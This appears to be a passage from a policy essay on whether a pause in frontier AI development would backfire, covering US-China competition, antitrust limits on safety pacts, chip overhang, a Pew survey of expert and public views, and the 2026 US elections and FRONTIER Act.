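Bostrom warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a pause could backfire. The most common worry is that China would carry on and take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this is less likely than it seems, because Chinese companies progress partly by following American ones. They learn from published models, copy methods that have already worked and sometimes obtain American secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six or seven months behind but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely.

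If the leader slowed down, its followers would therefore slow down too. If American companies waited an extra six months before releasing models, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from them. Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead, though perhaps by less than the companies fear. If each step in capability takes ten times as much computing power as the last, a company that gives up half its computing power falls behind by only about a third of a step.

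The estimates are uncertain, and delaying releases, the policy that best protects the US lead, does little about the danger inside the companies, because developers could still build more capable models in private. A longer halt would put the lead at greater risk than a slowdown, since Chinese companies could eventually catch up without help. Even Scher and colleagues, who want China inside the agreement, admit that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its technological lead.

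A pause could also put the most careful companies at a disadvantage while careless ones continued. A law that applied to every leading developer would solve this within one country. Without a law, companies would have to agree among themselves to pause, and competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, advise companies on how to reduce that legal risk. Governments could remove it more simply by setting the rules themselves.

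Another danger is that companies would keep buying chips during a pause and then use them all at once when it ended, causing a sudden jump in capability. This would be especially likely if the pause covered only the largest training runs. Tracking chips, as the draft agreement would, makes such a jump easier to predict, and lifting the limits in stages could make it smaller. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully and prepare the tools in advance, as the July signatories requested.

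### Who expects to gain

AI experts are much more likely than the public to think they will benefit from AI. *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a Pew Research Center report, compared 2024 surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. Of the experts, 76% expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public, while 43% of the public expected it to harm them. Nearly two thirds of the public thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, but only 39% of the experts did.

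The public could be wrong about AI's effects, and experts know more about what it can do. But experts have skills that AI companies pay for, so their expectations about their own lives are a poor guide to everyone else's. The survey is also two years old, so it doesn't capture how people reacted to the events of 2026.

In the November 2026 American elections, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to an NBC exit poll reported by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The question combines two issues, so a voter who agreed might care about a local data centre's effect on electricity bills and not about superintelligence. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to require more reports of safety incidents and audits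 of recursive self-improvement. Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two thirds of both houses, so the bill's supporters would also need Republican votes.
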